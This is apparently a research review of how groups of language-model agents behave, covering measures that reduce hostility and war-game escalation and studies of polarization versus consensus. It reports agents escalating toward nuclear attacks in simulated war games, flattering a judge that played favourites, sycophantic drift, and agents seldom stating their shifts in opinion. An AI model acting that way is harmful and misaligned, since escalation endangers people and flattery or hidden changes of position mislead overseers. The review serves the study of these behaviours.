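Researchers have tested several ways to reduce hostility or escalation. Their results are on different scales, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

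| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact hostile messages before storing them | Toxicity passed to other agents | 0.168 | 0.003 |
| Rewrite hostile messages before storing them | Toxicity passed to other agents | 0.168 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite only the summaries | Toxicity passed to other agents | 0.168 | 0.024 |
| Train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer calm replies | Toxicity passed to other agents | 0.130 | 0.061 |
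| Remove the threat of elimination | Competitive behaviour in essays | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| Keep the threat but add a fair judge | Competitive behaviour in essays | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Ask agents to consider de-escalation | War game escalation score | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Make the model's choices less random | War game escalation score | 6.4 | 3.3 |

Rewriting a hostile message before other agents see it is probably the most practical of these for a group of working agents. It does nearly as well as redaction and can preserve a true warning phrased as an insult. The training in the fourth row used pairs of replies, one from a hostile conversation and one from its constructive counterpart, and taught the model to prefer the calmer reply even after reading hostility. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a related method to create training data in which blunt user messages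 receive warm answers.

Changing the incentives had a larger effect on the Hunger Game Debate than adding a judge. Ma and colleagues also found that having the agents review one another reduced competitive behaviour, while a judge with favourites encouraged flattery. With a fair judge, however, accuracy on web searches fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suspect that this judge discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. Calm participants may also help, as they did in Durupinar's simulated crowd.

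The last two rows come from Elbaum and Panter, who reran Rivera and colleagues' war game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Less randomness may have lowered the score just by making accidental high-scoring actions rarer. Actions score from −2 for peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, so a model that occasionally picks an action at random will have a higher average even if it never reacts to provocation. The request to consider de-escalation is more promising, because it eliminated nuclear attacks and takes only a few words. However, the agents still escalated over the 14 days, reaching an average score of 6.5 on the last day instead of 11.1.

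## Whether agent populations polarize

In most experiments, agents that start out divided drift towards agreement. Opposing camps tend to last only when researchers give the agents firm personas, group loyalties or a choice of whom to listen to. A population can split into camps even while a quarrel between two of its agents dies down. Few researchers have tested whether emotional tone affects whether agents polarize.

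### Two kinds of polarization

Opinion polarization means that views move apart, while affective polarization means that opposing camps come to dislike each other, whether or not their opinions change. If everyone moves to the same extreme, neither has happened, because there is no opposing camp.

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, score opinions from −1 to 1 and keep splitting apart from extremity:

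polarization = average of (opinion − mean opinion)²

extremization = average distance of opinions from 0

*A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues, 2026) measures affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer" from political science, on which each agent rates its warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. The gap between an agent's ratings of its own camp and the other camp is a simple measure of dislike. Researchers can also compare the tone of replies to opponents with that of replies to allies.

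Suppose ten agents discuss a software release, where −1 means never ship it and 1 means ship it now:

| The ten agents | Mean opinion | Polarization | Extremization | Warmth to own camp / other camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: five at −0.2, five at 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 50 / 50 |
| Opinions split: five at −0.8, five at 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 50 / 50 |
| Only feelings split: opinions as at the start | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 80 / 20 |
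| One extreme: all ten at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | no other camp |

Average warmth is 50 in each of the first three rows, so a program that tracked only the average sentiment of the agents' remarks about each other would miss both splits.

### Why influence alone leads to agreement

In the classic model of opinion change, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears. Suppose one camp starts at 0.8 and the other at −0.8, and each agent gives its own camp nine times as much weight:

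new opinion = 0.9 × own camp's opinion + 0.1 × other camp's opinion

The first camp moves to 0.64 and the second to −0.64. The gap shrinks by a fifth every round, so it halves in about three. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, so no agent can become more extreme than the most extreme agent already is. To get lasting camps, something has to be added:

| Addition | Change to the rule | Gap after ten rounds (1.6 at the start) |
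|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.17 |
| Fixed personas | Half of every update is a return to the starting opinion | 1.33 |
| Selective exposure | The other camp's weight is 0 | 1.6 |
| Rejection of opponents | The other camp's weight is −0.1 and the agent's own camp's is 1.1 | 2.0, the maximum |

Only rejection pushes the camps further apart. The other two additions preserve some or all of an existing division. Tone could affect polarization by changing the weights, for example if agents ignore opponents who insult them or move away from those opponents' beliefs.

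Language model agents follow the averaging model in some ways. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had networks of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinions about bitcoin fell from about 0.4 to 0.1. Better-connected networks agreed sooner, at roughly the speed the averaging model predicts.

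But the agents did not settle on an average of their starting opinions. The model predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against with 32% accuracy, no better than guessing. Bitcoin discussions tended to end negatively and veganism discussions positively, even when most agents had started on the other side. The agents seem to have moved towards an opinion Gemini already had. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families even end up outside the range of the group's starting views, which averaging can't explain.

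The prompts also encouraged agreement, because they told each agent how much weight to give its own opinion and its neighbours'. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numbers for agents' own opinions, final disagreement doubled from 0.083 to 0.165 but stayed low.

### Agreement from a divided start

Earlier experiments also ended in agreement. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had ten GPT-3.5 agents exchange tweets about 15 claims known to be true or false, such as that global warming is a conspiracy. Opinions ranged from −2 to 2 and were evenly spread at the start, with a standard deviation of 1.49. When the claim was false, the average ended at −1.33 and the standard deviation fell to 0.60. The agents mostly came to agree on the truth, whatever character they were playing.

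Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". The final standard deviation rose to 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. The 1.52 is almost exactly the agents' starting value. The instruction mostly preserved existing disagreements, as selective exposure does in the averaging model, although the paper calls the result fragmentation.

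Facts may be a special case, since models learn the right answers in training. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) therefore used a question with no right answer, whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They ran populations of 140 agents on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At each step, one agent tried to persuade another, and the second agent could shift its opinion by one point on a seven-point scale.

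Even when half the agents started out strongly agreeing with the statement and half strongly disagreeing, the population came to agree with it. This happened both when the statement was that the ship is the same and when it was that the ship is different. Because these statements contradict each other, the agents must have been drifting towards the answer "agree" rather than towards a view about ships.

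The preprint attributes this partly to sycophancy. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), argues instead that agents accept some opinions more readily than others. Mistral agents, for example, usually moved towards a partner who agreed with the statement and seldom towards one who disagreed. This bias did not overcome every majority. When 101 of the 140 Llama agents strongly disagreed at the start and the rest disagreed less strongly, the population stayed on the disagreeing side.

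*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) notes that the agents in this work had no distinct personalities and that any agent could meet any other. Both limitations make agreement more likely.

### Personas, group labels and selective listening

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides the clearest test of what keeps camps apart. Ten agents, each with a one-sentence persona, discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and answered the same six survey questions after every round. In some runs, each agent chose which of the others to take seriously and heard only those. In others, the agents had group labels and gave more weight to their own group. In a control, the agents answered the survey repeatedly without any discussion.

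The table shows the standard deviation of opinions at the end, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.47 at the start.

| Model | No discussion | Everyone hears everyone | Agents choose whom to hear | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
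| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 5's agents ended up close together both when they read one another and in the control, where they didn't. So their agreement came from a shared cause, like the shared backend in the two-agent debates, rather than from influence.

GPT-4.1 is the only model whose opinions spread out under group labels, from 0.47 to 0.58. But they spread to 0.60 when the agents had no discussion, so the labels may have kept discussion from moderating the agents rather than driven them apart. Selective listening may also have preserved existing division rather than added to it. GPT-4.1's agents tended to drop peers they disagreed with and stayed more divided, while the agents of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 showed no such preference and converged.

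Firmer personas made a larger difference. With ten agents committed to one side or the other, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash kept two camps, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91. Claude Opus 5's camps collapsed, and only 60% of its agents ended on the side they started on. Discussion was responsible here, since every agent kept to its side when it had no peers to read. No model's population polarized from a neutral start.

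### Network shape and rival persuaders

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tests what happens when either one agent or two opposing agents try to persuade the rest of a network. The study covers 4,400 runs with four GPT and Gemini models, 55 policy statements, and five networks of 18 to 42 agents, whose connections come from real Twitter accounts. After each of a run's ten rounds, the researchers estimated each remaining agent's opinion from the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

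A single persuader was usually effective. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of agents moved noticeably towards it. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did, perhaps because agents there heard from so many others. But when there were two persuaders, the first won over more agents in the densest network (49% to 68%) than in the sparser ones (37% to 55%). Only one dense network was tested, so some other feature of it could explain these differences. The agents' starting opinions also depended on their positions in the network.

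The agents became more divided when two persuaders competed. With GPT-4o, the share that ended up opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two, and more than half of the agents started neutral and then swung back and forth. The average opinion on each topic ended much closer to the model's own default than with a single persuader. A company that adds a second agent to argue the other side may therefore divide the individual agents, while their average opinion mostly reflects the model's default.

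The agents seldom mentioned changing their minds. They explicitly hardened a position in 0.11% of their messages and reversed one outright in 0.18%, so someone reading the messages would have missed most of the shifts in position.

Network shape matters less in some settings. In 1,280 simulations of medical discussions, *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* found that network shape and assigned roles changed individual agents' revisions but had little effect on the population's consensus. Adding models trained as specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus.

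Separate groups can also move apart without any group dividing internally. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents debate policy options for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, so an exact rerun gave an identical transcript. When they changed only the scenario's formatting or wording, not its meaning, the committees diverged and often made different decisions.

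Shimao and colleagues also repeated identical prompts on commercial models, whose outputs still vary slightly between runs. In one scenario, when no agent had an assigned role, the distance between runs grew by about 2% per round for committees of one model and 10% for mixed committees. Between rounds 3 and 20, this multiplies the distance by about 1.5 and 5, respectively. They do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense. This divergence is another reason for experiments on tone to control for rewording, but it is not polarization, because the five agents in each committee may agree perfectly.

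### Who follows whom, and what the feed shows

On a social network, agents can choose their own company. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 GPT-4o mini agents personas based on American survey respondents and let them post, repost and follow one another. To measure how far the agents sorted themselves by party, they used the E–I index:

E–I index = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

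The average was −0.84, which means 92% of ties were within a party. This is sorting rather than polarization, since Larooij and Törnberg did not measure whether opinions or feelings changed. In the averaging model, if each camp gave the other 8% of the weight, the gap between them would halve in about four rounds. Sorting would therefore keep opinions apart only if combined with fixed personas or rejection.

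Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes to the platform. Showing more posts from the other party and hiding users' biographies both had little effect on sorting. A chronological feed cut the most popular agent's following from 203 to 56 on average, but it did not reduce sorting, and it strengthened the tendency of more partisan agents to attract followers. Ranking posts by signs of empathy and reasoning worked best, but 87% of ties were still within a party.

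Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured agents' opinions with and without recommendations of either new connections or individual posts. The recommended agents and posts came from those who shared many connections with the recipient and, in some runs, also held similar opinions. Average polarization and extremization were up to 0.12 higher with recommendations than without. The recommendations also gave agents more to read, so a fairer comparison would give them extra posts chosen at random. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites a study by Piao and colleagues in which polarization emerged in networks that thousands of agents formed themselves.

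A feed could also favour emotional posts. In *twony*, Münker and Rettinger built a small simulated platform that can sort posts by time or by emotional intensity. A classifier scores each post for joy, optimism, trust, anger, fear and pessimism, and agents reply only to posts near the top of the feed. Münker and Rettinger argue that the emotional ranking amplifies contagion and polarization, but *twony* is a demonstration and reports no measurements to support this. All its agents see the same feed, so it can't show what happens when each camp reads different posts.

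### Does emotion push camps apart?

Most of these studies can't answer this question, because they neither changed nor measured emotional tone:

| Study | Main outcome | Emotional tone varied? | Emotional tone measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Opinion | No | No |
| Cau and colleagues | Opinion | No | Only appeals to emotion, as a type of fallacy |
| Yazici and colleagues | Opinion | No | No, their "sentiment" score runs from against to for |
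| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | Opinion | No | No |
| *Belief Cascades* | Opinion | No | No, only persuasion strategies |
| Shimao and colleagues | Choice of policy | No | No |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Who follows whom | Indirectly, by promoting empathetic posts | Only to rank posts |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Opinion | Yes, in one test | No |
| Malvicini and colleagues | Warmth towards parties | No | No |
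| Münker and Rettinger | Emotion in posts | Indirectly, through the feed | Yes, but without published results |

Only Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested tone directly. Agents in their study responded differently to neutral and aggressive messages that expressed the same stance, and the numerical opinion models they considered did not capture this difference. Tone can therefore matter apart from stance, but this doesn't show that aggression creates camps. If aggression halved the weight that agents give the other camp in the averaging model, the gap between the camps would still shrink, but it would take about seven rounds to halve instead of three. The camps would move further apart only if the weight were negative, as when agents reject their opponents.

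There is even less evidence on affective polarization. Malvicini and colleagues ran 154 conversations between Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, one playing a Democrat and the other a Republican. Half the conversations were about immigration and half about the meaning of life. Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by about 6 points out of 100 on both topics, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose by about 1. The study had no control group that answered the warmth questions twice without chatting, so some of the change may have come from repeating the questions.

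*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that political comments people wrote with a model's help tended to reinforce the view they were replying to, but in a less hostile tone. A population of agents could likewise become more extreme in its opinions while sounding friendlier.

The best case that emotion drives polarization combines results from several experiments. Agents can respond to aggressive wording as well as to the stance behind it, some agents prefer to listen to those they agree with, and disagreeable agents in Durupinar's crowd answered anger with anger. If aggression also made opponents harder to persuade, and a feed promoted angry posts, two camps might almost completely stop influencing each other. But this requires camps that already exist and a backend that maintains its personas, as GPT-4.1 does.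 Nobody has shown the whole sequence in one population.

The evidence that shared training leads agents to agree is stronger. Gemini agents ended up on the same side of the bitcoin question after very different starts, and Claude Opus 5's agents came to agree without reading one another's output. In these populations, every agent ran on the same model, usually with a mild persona and plenty of contact with the other side. A single determined persuader can also overcome this tendency to agree.

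Shared training might create camps in a population that runs on several models. If two models have different default opinions on an issue, agents running on the same model could move toward its default and away from agents running on the other. Researchers could test this by having equal numbers of agents on each model argue about the issue, calmly in one version and furiously in the other. If camps form in both versions, the models' defaults are enough to explain them, but if they form only in the furious version, tone is part of the cause.
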